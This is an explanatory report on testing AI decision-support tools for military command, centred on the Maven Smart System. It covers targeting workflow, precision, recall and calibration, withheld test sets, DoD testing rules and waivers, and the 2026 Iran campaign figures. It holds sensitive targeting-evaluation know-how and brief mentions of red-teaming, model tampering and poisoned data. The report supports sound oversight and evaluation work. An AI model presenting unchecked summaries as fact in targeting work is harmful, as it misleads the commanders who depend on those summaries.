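# Testing AI Decision-Support Tools for Military Command: Validation, Red-Teaming, Updates and Operator Trust

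## What the tools do in a headquarters and what testing means

A military decision-support system is software that offers information or recommendations and leaves a person to accept or reject them. Armed forces have used such software for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) mentions a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It follows fixed rules and always gives the same answer to the same input, so an engineer can check it against the formula. The newer tools, which merge intelligence reports, nominate targets and propose plans, contain machine-learning models whose behaviour comes from statistical patterns in large datasets. Armies have no formula to check these tools against, so they have to test them on examples, and the results are reliable only to the extent that the examples resemble the war in which the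 tools are used.

The tools are used in the command loop, the repeated cycle in which a headquarters gathers information, interprets it, chooses an action, orders it and assesses the result. They differ from autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. A person using a decision-support system still makes the decision, so the system's reliability depends both on how often its advice is right and on what the person does when it is wrong. Nadibaidze and her co-authors use the word "support" warily because a tool may also weaken its user's judgement.

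### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented example is Project Maven, an American program. It began in April 2017 as an effort to apply machine learning to drone footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, recalled in his *Written Statement for the Record* for a House subcommittee that analysts at the time spent sixteen-hour days watching video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took its place.

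"Maven" now means either the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in imagery, or the Maven Smart System, the platform on which staff see the output of those models together with much else. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the two. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine Corps describes the platform as government-owned and contractor-operated.

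Maven has spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a contract for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a function. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. The counts are not quite consistent. In May, Stanley still gave "over 50 thousand" while also claiming a four-fold increase, and CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. A "user" may also be anyone from a targeting officer to a clerk, since the Marines file their routine situation reports through a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available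 service-wide*).

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the platform become a "program of record", a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. His letter also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's AI office and made the Army responsible for future contracting, according to a Reuters story that Newsmax carried as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Whether the Pentagon met the deadline is unclear. In May, Stanley described the transition as under way. Eight weeks after the deadline, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, still mentioned only the directive. By then the Pentagon had renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and its spokespeople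 would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System. The budget request for fiscal 2027 does suggest that the platform will be permanent, as it includes more than $1.5 billion to widen access, according to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*.

Much less is public about other forces. Israel reportedly used systems called Gospel and Lavender after the attacks of 7 October 2023, and Nadibaidze and her co-authors review what is known of them. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian forces received target coordinates from Maven in 2022. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025. Georgetown University researchers found decision-support systems among thousands of procurement requests from China's People's Liberation Army, but such requests show what an army wants to buy and very little about which systems it has fielded or how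 it tests them.

### One target, from sensor to assessment

Suppose a mobile missile launcher drives out of a shed and parks under some trees. This example is invented, but it uses functions that Palantir and the Pentagon have described for Maven.

The software puts drone video, satellite images, radar signals, intercepted radio calls and other sensor data on one map. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, which cites Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. People decide where to point the sensors, and that determines which places the software has no sensor data for.

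A computer-vision model then finds an object in the video and draws a yellow box around it with a label. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. An analyst decides whether the object in the box is a launcher. The analyst can easily reject a wrong box, but if the model misses an object, there is no box to prompt a check.

The next task is intelligence fusion, which means combining reports from several sensors and sources into one estimate of what is where. The software links the box to the radar signal and the radio call and displays one launcher at one location. A person decides whether the three reports concern the same vehicle and whether it is still there. The human share of this work may be shrinking. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the geospatial agency, said in March 2026 that by June Maven would send commanders some intelligence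 that was "100 percent machine-generated".

Once a target is on the map, a recommender proposes aircraft or missiles that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. For bigger problems, the software can draft a course of action, which is a candidate plan with forces, tasks and timing that a commander compares with others. Staff choose among the options, and someone has to ask whether the list omits the best one.

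Staff officers then check the identification, the law, the civilians nearby and the position of their own troops. The software gives them map layers, records and summaries. People familiar with the system told the BBC that language models also helped to prepare one-page reports for superiors, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. A commander may therefore read one model's summary of a target that another model found.

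The commander approves, refuses or waits. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets. After the strike, the software displays new imagery from the sensors, and an analyst decides whether the launcher is gone. This last step is especially important to testers because the headquarters may learn whether the yellow box marked a real launcher. Often it won't, because a burning wreck under the trees proves only that the missile hit something, which could have been a decoy.

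### Different models, different faults

Information about the launcher passed through several kinds of software before it reached the commander, and a test that suits one kind can miss faults in another.

Object-recognition models learn from labelled images, millions of them in Maven's case. Their errors come from how objects look. A model may miss a launcher under unfamiliar netting or mistake a fuel truck for a launcher. Each error occurs in a particular image, so a tester who knows what the image shows can count it.

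Fusion software can process each report correctly and still combine them into a false picture. It may merge two reports about different vehicles, count one vehicle twice, or keep a building marked as a barracks long after the soldiers have moved out. Out-of-date intelligence reportedly led to the strike on an Iranian school on the first day of the 2026 war, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. Testing the image model alone would not reveal such faults.

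In Maven, large language models answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections, summarise reports and draft courses of action. These models generate text, and they can make things up. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions and, when asked about things that do not exist, made up answers up to 94 percent of the time. These rates should not be carried over to Maven, because the benchmark dates from April 2025, several generations of models ago, and a general quiz is a different task from summarising a report that the model has in front of it. The benchmark is still useful for showing the kind of error to expect, which is harder to catch than a vision error. An analyst can check a wrong box on a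 picture by looking at the picture, but an error in what looks like a competent staff paper can be caught only by going back to the sources. Terrill reports that, according to officials, Maven processes about six million pages of text a day, so nobody will check most of it this way.

### What the figures from Iran count

The largest reported use of these tools has been in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Accounts of the campaign often cite two numbers, which are not equally well supported.

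Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* attributes the count of 1,000 targets hit on the first day to Central Command, and Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gave the same number that week. The count does not show what Maven contributed that day, which is described only in press reports and outside analysis. Kane and Chaudhry, relying on *The Washington Post*, write that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. CSIS says only that Maven helped strike more than 1,000. According to Terrill, officials went further about the first 96 hours, saying they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets.

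The figure of 13,000 comes from Stanley. He wrote to Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets", and he told a conference in May that it was "13,000 targets in 38 days", as Breaking Defense reported. Some writers have since reported the figure as strikes, but one target may take several strikes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets among them, 1,500 in air defence and 1,450 in industry, which leaves around 8,000 in other categories.

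The average is about 340 targets a day. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, claims that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take fifty people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. That is a little over 14 seconds per strike. The figure comes from a vendor and covers only planning, and other people may review the result without time pressure. But if they reviewed it at a similar pace, they would have little time to judge each strike.

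Stanley told Congress that "the question now is not whether it works". His evidence was the number of users, the volume of data, the targets struck and the time saved. These figures measure output, and they would look the same whether one label in fifty was wrong or one in five. He has also said that his office tests its algorithms diligently, which may well be true, but the war figures are not a substitute for the test results.

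### The vocabulary of testing

To score a tool, testers need ground truth, the independently established correct answer. This is easy to get on a training range, because soldiers can park 50 launchers and record where they are. Suppose the model then marks 40 objects as launchers, and 30 of them are.

- Precision is the share of the tool's positive calls that are correct: 30 / 40, or 75 percent. Poor precision sends missiles at fuel trucks.
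- Recall is the share of real positives that the tool finds: 30 / 50, or 60 percent. Poor recall leaves launchers free to fire.

If engineers let the model draw a box on weaker evidence, it usually finds more launchers but also mislabels more fuel trucks as launchers. Calibration is a separate measure of how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred objects that the model labels "launcher, 90 percent", about ninety should be launchers. If only sixty are, an officer who strikes only these high-scoring objects will still hit the wrong thing in forty of every hundred strikes.

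Combat provides poor ground truth for evaluating a model. Damage assessment covers only the targets that the force attacked, and launchers that the model missed do not appear in any log. Combat can therefore provide some evidence about precision but almost none about recall, which is one reason a successful campaign is a weak substitute for a test.

Validation means showing that a tool does what its users need in the conditions in which they will use it. A tool that scores highly at finding launchers in the desert has not been validated for a corps that expects to fight in forest. Developmental tests take place while engineers are building the tool, to find faults and check specifications. For example, they might run the model over archived video and discover that it misses launchers at dusk. In an operational test, typical users work with the tool in realistic conditions and testers judge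 whether it serves the mission. A brigade staff might use it through a three-day exercise, short of sleep and under jamming, against an opponent who hides his launchers. The same code can pass the developmental test and fail the operational one because tired people use the tool differently.

Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst might confirm a yellow box around a bus because the tool's earlier boxes that night were all correct. Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice that is at least as good as the alternative, as when an analyst ignores a correct alert today because the tool mistook a tractor for a launcher yesterday.

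| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error | Acting on wrong advice | An officer orders a strike on a fuel truck that the tool labelled a launcher |
| Omission error | Failing to act because the system gave no prompt | An analyst skims past a visible launcher that has no box around it |
| Seeded error | A known wrong output that testers insert to see whether the operator catches it | Testers label a bus as a launcher and wait for someone to object |
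| Distribution shift | A difference between the data behind a model's training or test and the data it meets in use | A model that learned from summer imagery meets snow |
| Red-teaming | An assigned team's deliberate attempts to make a system fail as an adversary would | The team tries paint patterns until the model overlooks a launcher |
| Regression test | A check on whether an update has broken something that worked before | After an update for ships, testers rerun the launcher images |
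| MLOps | The practices and software for building, testing, releasing, monitoring and updating models continuously | A pipeline retrains the launcher model and logs which version each headquarters runs |
| Authority to operate | The formal security approval that a US government system needs before it runs on a network | An official clears the tool for a secret network, which leaves its accuracy an open question |

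### Why a pass does not last

A model's test result goes out of date faster than a bridge's load test, most obviously because the enemy adapts. Crews who lose launchers start to park under cloth, move at dusk and build decoys, and the better the tool works, the more reason they have to study it.

The data can also change without any enemy action. If a model finds 90 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary trucks, then in a test area with 100 launchers and 1,000 trucks it makes 90 correct calls and 10 false ones, a precision of 90 percent. In a busy highway region with 10 launchers and 10,000 trucks, the same model makes 9 correct calls and 100 false ones. Its precision falls to about 8 percent, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are unchanged. An analyst who learned in the test area to trust the model's detections would now be wrong about eleven times out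 of twelve.

The model inside a tool can also be replaced. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a spokesperson confirmed in October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sankar as saying that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact. He named the successors as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He may be right about the impact, but he speaks for the vendor, and any earlier test of Maven's summaries or draft plans that relied on Claude was a test of a different tool. Replacements will be frequent, since Pentagon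 strategy calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of their release.

Users also change the tools after testing. Stanley told a conference in September, approvingly, that operators take the process his office gives them and "reconstruct it". During the first two weeks of Epic Fury, specialists at Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 applications inside Maven, with a first version due within 24 hours of each request. About half remain in use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which relies on a single interview. No test from January could have covered these applications. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Stanley, whom ExecutiveGov quotes. Staff switch between screens much less as a result, but this can also remove an independent display that might have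 helped someone notice a mistake. If Mazol's figures are right, about half of those using Maven in September 2026 had not been using it in January, and a trial with practised targeting officers is weak evidence of how these newcomers will treat a yellow box.

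## Who sets the standard of evidence and who can waive it

American rules for testing military AI specify in detail what evidence a programme must collect, but mostly let the programme decide how good the results must be. Their legal force varies. A statute binds the Pentagon until Congress changes it. The department's own instructions and manuals bind its staff, but its leaders can grant exceptions. Guidebooks and frameworks are only advice. These differences became much more important in January 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a board that can waive any requirement not found in statute.

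### What a programme must show

The binding text that deals most directly with AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It governs operational testing of systems that contain AI, along with live-fire testing, which checks whether a system survives attack and, if it is a weapon, how lethal it is. A programme that wanted to field the launcher-finding tool would have to produce these documents:

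| Document | What it must contain | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Test strategy | Metrics such as precision and recall, a safety evaluation, and a way to evaluate people and tool together | Shows which tests support which acquisition decisions |
| Data management and validation plan | The preparation, quality and limitations of the datasets | Lets testers judge whether the examples resemble the mission |
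| Data card | How the developer collected, processed and secured a dataset | Goes into the test strategy |
| Model card | What the model can and cannot do, with its scores | Goes into the test strategy |
| Operational test plan | Conditions that could push the tool outside its limits, and when and how often the model retrains | Guides the test itself |
| Monitoring plan | Changes in the design or the environment that may call for more testing | Goes into the test strategy and applies after fielding |

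Much of the manual's rigour comes from dividing the data into four sets. The developer trains the model on one and tunes its settings on another from the same source. Engineers call the tuning data a validation dataset, a confusing name because a good score on it does not show that the tool does what its users need. The developer and testers then score the finished model on a test set that they share. Finally, the testers run it on an independent test set that they never show the developer, who could otherwise, even unintentionally, adjust the model until it did well on those images and badly on others. No image in this set may appear in the other three, and the set must include conditions absent from the training data. If the launcher finder was trained on summer imagery, for example, the testers might use pictures taken in snow.

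Programmes on a special oversight list must submit their plans to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who supervises operational testing across the Pentagon. The director also decides whether these programmes may deviate from the manual. The under secretary for research and engineering approves the developmental testing strategy for some of the largest programmes. For the others he oversees, he only advises the official who decides whether the programme goes ahead.

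None of this sets a minimum precision or recall. The manual describes training a model repeatedly until it reaches "the required performance metrics", and the programme sets those metrics itself when it writes its requirements. That is defensible, since more errors are acceptable in a tool that sorts supply requests than in one that labels targets, but it means that two programmes with very different error rates can both comply.

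The same problem exists between the services, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a naval engineering officer. Each service's testers decide for themselves which statistical methods are valid, how large a sample they need and which attacks to try. In Courtney's example, the Air Force has certified a model to predict faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt the model for ships' turbines, Navy testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence.

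A bigger gap is that the manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI, including language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Pentagon planned to add them once test procedures had matured. The department's general testing rules presumably still cover a tool like Maven as a whole, but the detailed requirements for data and model cards would apply only to the model that draws the yellow box, not to the language model that summarises the intelligence about what is in it.

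### Advice that a programme can ignore

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is intended for government test teams. It explains that nobody can test such a system exhaustively because small changes in the input can alter the output, the inner workings of some models are opaque, and engineers change the configuration so often that a result may not carry over to the next version. It recommends involving testers while the developer is still building the model, checking early that the requirements are testable, and using test results to shape the concept of employment, which describes how a force will use the system. This work is meant to inform engineering and acquisition decisions, but a programme can make those decisions without it. The guidebook leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions.

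The Pentagon's AI office published a test strategy framework and accompanying guidance in 2024. They cover matters that the core software rules treat only generally, such as how to set a performance standard for a model whose output varies and how to map the conditions in which it works acceptably. A programme can probably ignore them too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the Pentagon's test guidance in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) as "generally not binding and therefore optional to follow".

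*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines how much this matters in practice. Lugo and Davis invented two programmes: a targeting tool that fuses imagery, radar and intercepted signals and makes recommendations to a person, and, as a control, conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They took both through the planning phase of the Pentagon's main route for buying software and examined the rules for guidance to the programme office on data, testing, cybersecurity, later changes to the tool and human oversight. They rated the guidance on each topic as explicit, partial or absent.

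For the targeting tool, the guidance on testing was explicit only if the office also found and applied the AI office's optional documents. Lugo and Davis rated the other four areas partial. For example, the rules did not clearly require a record linking each fielded version to its training data, model weights and settings. Without one, the office might be unable to tell whether a bad recommendation came from a software fault or poisoned data. The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps are specific to AI.

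One person did all the rating, and the study involved no real programme. Its list of governing documents also omits Manual 5000.101, which requires documentation of datasets and a monitoring plan, so some of the partial ratings may be too harsh. But if an acquisition specialist can compile such a list without the manual, an ordinary programme office might miss it too.

### Thirty days and the Barrier Removal Board

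In the Pentagon's AI strategy, a memorandum issued on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the AI office to arrange deliveries from vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He made this a primary criterion for buying models. No headquarters has to switch to a new model within those 30 days, but the department must be able to deploy it by then, whatever state the tests are in.

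Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with authorities to operate, contracting rules and restrictions on sharing data. He told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive non-statutory requirements and refer other obstacles to more senior officials. He said in a speech, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

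The board's waiver power is broad. A departmental manual requires model cards, withheld test sets and monitoring plans, so the board appears able to waive them. It cannot waive the law that, as GAO notes, requires the director of operational testing to approve the operational test plans of major defence programmes. Smaller software purchases may not have the protection of that law.

The arrangement also creates a conflict between two of one official's roles, because the under secretary who approves developmental test strategies for some of the largest programmes also established the board that can excuse programmes from testing rules. The memorandum does not require the board to consult the director of operational testing or to publish its waivers. No list of waivers appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board has waived duplicate paperwork or an entire test.

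The strategy's measures of success also favour speed. The AI office must track how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission effect. Hegseth set no limit on errors. Usage counts would not show that a tool is often wrong, though a serious measure of mission effect might.

### What Congress and the White House added

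Congress had already legislated on the subject in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of them meant to speed adoption. The most important for testing is section 1533, summarised by Courtney, which required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until mid-June, to write an AI cybersecurity policy covering threats such as model tampering and malicious prompts. Section 1535 created a steering committee of senior officials whose work includes policy on evaluation.

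Since these duties are statutory, the board cannot waive them. Unless Congress also puts the new team's standards into law, they will be departmental policy, and the board could presumably excuse a programme from them.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed in June. Two of the policy's four pillars are faster adoption and assurance. Assurance means that AI systems must be reliable, robust and controllable, and that agencies must test them. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps testers, because their results would become obsolete if a vendor changed a model without telling them.

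Kane and Chaudhry are too hard on this memorandum in two places. It gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can bring in new models quickly, but it does not require them to deploy those models within a month. The 30-day target that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to it comes from Hegseth's strategy. They also complain that the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance. It puts no single office in overall charge, but it does direct the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standard test methods within 120 days.

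That put the deadline in early October 2026. The test methods go first to two White House officials for review, and the government will publish them only "where appropriate", so the lack of a public release does not show whether the agencies met the deadline.

In May 2026 the Pentagon approved models from eight companies for its classified networks, though some contracts were still unfinished (Breaking Defense, 2026). This approval is little evidence of accuracy on any military task. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department did not expand its evaluation capacity to match this adoption. They add that it missed its own July deadline for showing that its seven priority AI projects worked, and had said nothing about their status by mid-August.

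The offices that would do the checking are short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported a GAO finding that the office responsible for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. GAO also records that in May 2025 the Secretary ordered the office of the director of operational testing to drop any functions that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that the Pentagon had cut that office in half, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The director's legal duties remain, so the smaller staff must either review each plan less thoroughly or take longer over it, which would delay the programmes that the cut was supposed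 to help.

### Is testing what causes the delay?

The case for speed is serious, because a headquarters that waits six months for a better model spends those six months using a worse one. If the current launcher finder misses 20 of every 50 launchers and its successor would miss 10, the delay lets ten more go unseen for every 50 that pass the sensors, and some of those will fire. Courtney writes that authority to operate routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. The Army may need a separate assessment before it can take a tool from an office network into the field. Hegseth holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also expects the department to learn faster by putting tools in operators' hands, gathering their feedback within days and updating the tools before the enemy can adapt.

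The launcher arithmetic, however, holds only if the new model is better at this task, which is what a test is supposed to establish. A language model can beat its predecessor on public benchmarks and still be worse at copying grid references into a target summary. If the new launcher finder labels more buses as launchers, fielding it early also leads to deaths. Hegseth's comparison of risks may have a different result for a tool that drafts travel orders than for one that nominates targets, but his memorandum applies the same 30 days to both.

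Kane and Chaudhry add that haste can defeat its own purpose, because operators who keep running into failures that nobody warned them about will stop trusting the tool and work around it. This is plausible, although they offer no experiment to support it. The opposite danger, that operators will trust a fluent but untested tool too much, seems just as real. Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many non-statutory barriers long overdue, but they complain that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly.

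GAO's audit gives some reason to doubt that testing is the main cause of delay. GAO spent more than two years comparing the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies, visited three test organisations and examined documents from eight weapon programmes. In its account, tests tend to reveal that a programme's original plan was unrealistic, though programmes often blame the testing for their delays. GAO recommends involving testers earlier, testing in repeated cycles and continuing to ask users what they need. The policies for most weapon spending largely lacked these practices, while those for software and urgent purchases contained some of them. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The audit covers weapon systems in general, so it does not establish how long a language model's test should take.

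Much of the dispute also conflates different kinds of delay. Speeding up an authority to operate, which concerns only security, does not reduce the evidence about accuracy. Running a new model over a stored set of test images may take only hours, but collecting the images, establishing ground truth and arranging trials with real staff take months. A 30-day target therefore allows a decent test of a replacement model if the testers already have a withheld dataset and an agreed error limit, but almost certainly not if they have to start from nothing. So cutting spending on the people and datasets that make quick testing possible is a poor way to save money, even for someone who cares only about speed.

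### Writing a claim that a test can refute

The White House memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, "without failure, under given conditions". No statistical model works without failure, so a programme has to write down how much failure it will accept, and where. A testable claim names the task, the conditions, the error limit and the confidence. For the launcher finder, one such claim might read:

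> Version 4.2 labels no more than 1 percent of civilian buses and lorries as launchers in daylight drone video of temperate farmland taken from 2,000 to 4,000 metres. The confidence level for this claim is 95 percent.

The claim determines how many vehicles the test needs. If the true error rate were exactly 1 percent, the model's chance of getting *n* independently chosen vehicles right would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 percent at 299 vehicles. A model that handles 299 buses and lorries without an error has therefore met the claim. If the testers want to allow one error, they need 473 vehicles. They have to choose the number beforehand, because a tester who keeps adding vehicles until the model passes will eventually pass some bad models.

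| Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free cases needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 2 percent | 149 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | about 3,000 |

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a model's performance. In the earlier example, 30 of the model's 40 boxes were correct, a precision of 75 percent, but we can say with 95 percent confidence only that its true precision is above about 61 percent. Even that requires the cases to be independent, and 300 frames of one bus on one road are closer to a single case than to 300.

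The claim about buses is not enough by itself, because a model that never drew a box would satisfy it. The programme also needs a claim about recall, for instance that the model finds at least 85 percent of launchers in the same conditions. In a test with 200 launchers, it could miss no more than 21. It is also better to limit the error rate among civilian vehicles than to promise a certain precision, because precision depends on how much civilian traffic there is, as in the earlier highway example.

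The same method works for text. A programme could claim that no more than 2 percent of one-page target summaries contain a statement about place, time or identity that the source reports do not support. To support that claim, it would need 149 summaries without such an error, and someone would have to check each one against its sources. This is slow work, and because the manual excludes generative AI, a programme does not have to produce this kind of evidence.

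A written claim would also make waivers more precise. If the testers have no winter imagery when the 30 days run out, the board could approve the tool for summer use only, and a commander would know that its yellow boxes had not been tested in snow. If the board waives the test altogether, the commander has only the vendor's figure. The claim covers only version 4.2, so version 4.3 would need its own test.

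## Testing tools that find and fuse intelligence

To test a claim like the one about version 4.2, testers first define the vehicles they care about and the conditions in which the tool will work. They withhold a set of images, establish what those images show and choose how to score the tool. Then they compare results by terrain, weather, sensor and region, try data unlike the training data, and finally run the whole chain from sensor to display. The early steps are ordinary machine-learning practice. Testing fusion, old records and the whole chain is harder, and much less has been published on how to do it.

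### Building the test set

The people who label the test data have to decide whether a burnt-out launcher, an inflatable copy or a lorry on the same chassis counts as a launcher. If wrecks count, a tool that flags them will score well even though it would direct missiles at launchers that are already destroyed. The test also needs plenty of cranes and fuel trucks, because a model that can tell launchers from family cars may still fail on these.

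Radar researchers have long separated easy conditions from hard ones. They usually test on MSTAR, a public collection from the late 1990s of radar images of ten military vehicle types. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes MSTAR's "standard" condition and several "extended" ones, which change the vehicle's version, add noise or alter the depression angle, the angle at which the radar points down. In the standard test, the angle changes only from 17 degrees in training to 15 in testing, while one of the extended tests goes to 45.

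The testers then withhold part of the data for testing. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives 10 to 30 percent as common practice, but how testers choose the data matters more than how much they withhold. Drone video of one parked launcher contains thousands of nearly identical frames. If testers divide the frames at random, the model will have trained on near copies of almost every test image. Testers can reduce this risk by assigning all the images from a given site, day or vehicle to either training or testing. Public images carry a similar risk, because a commercial model may already have trained on them.

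Even when training and test images are cleanly separated, a model can score well by learning the wrong thing. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR that classified 99.1 percent of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in the middle of every image and retrained the network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. It still named the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The training and test images share the same ground clutter, so the network can recognise the spot where each vehicle was parked.

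Shaya repeated the experiment on *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a newer and much larger Chinese dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types in several kinds of surroundings. This time, some tests used scenes absent from training. Each row below shows the score of a network trained and tested on the kind of input listed. Guessing would score 2.5 percent.

| What the network saw | Accuracy on familiar scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
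|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 percent | 22.8 percent |
| Background only | 75.6 percent | 6.9 percent |
| Vehicle only | 94.7 percent | 30.8 percent |

The network did better on new scenes when the background was removed. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better than an ordinary one. It relied more on the background and scored 16.8 percent on whole images from new scenes. The study is a single-author preprint, and naming one of 40 vehicle types is harder than separating launchers from everything else. But the blanking test takes little work, and any programme could run it. If a tool still reports launchers after they have been erased from the images, its score is weak evidence that it can recognise them.

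### Ground truth that is secret or unknowable

On a test range, soldiers know what they parked and where, but for imagery from real operations, testers usually have to rely on analysts' labels, which are sometimes wrong. According to widely repeated figures, Maven's success rate was about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. If testers had graded a flawless model against those analysts' labels, it would have scored 84 percent. Two analysts should therefore label each image separately, without seeing the box the model drew, and a third should settle disagreements.

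Secrecy limits the test too, because the best pictures of an enemy's newest launcher may come from a source that an intelligence agency won't reveal to a vendor, or even to most testers. The test set then contains whatever vehicles the force can borrow. A recent European recording campaign used T-62 and T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry carriers and Soviet-designed howitzers, which are good stand-ins for only some opponents. Secrecy also means that outsiders can rarely check the accuracy figures that officials and companies announce.

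Testers have no list of the launchers an enemy hid successfully, so they can't calculate a tool's recall directly. They can instead estimate the total number of launchers with a method from wildlife biology. Suppose one search team finds 40 launchers in an area, a second team finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the launchers there, the total is 30 / 0.6, or 50. But this works only if the two teams miss launchers independently. If both overlook everything under netting, the estimate is too low and the tool's recall looks better than it is.

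Inferences about intentions are even harder to test. A tool might label a convoy "preparing to attack", and even after the war nobody may know whether it was. Testers can check whether the vehicles were there and whether they moved, but they can't reliably score the inference about intent, so a programme shouldn't quote an accuracy figure for it.

### Scoring a search for rare targets

Suppose the sensors scan 10,000 objects, of which 1 percent are launchers. The tool flags 90 percent of the launchers (its recall) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other objects.

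| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged objects are launchers, so precision is about 15 percent. An analyst who checks the flags will reject more than five for every launcher confirmed. The tool classified 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy, but a broken tool that never flagged anything would score 99 percent. The Department of Defense makes the same point in its guidebook with an imaginary terrorism predictor that always outputs "no attack".

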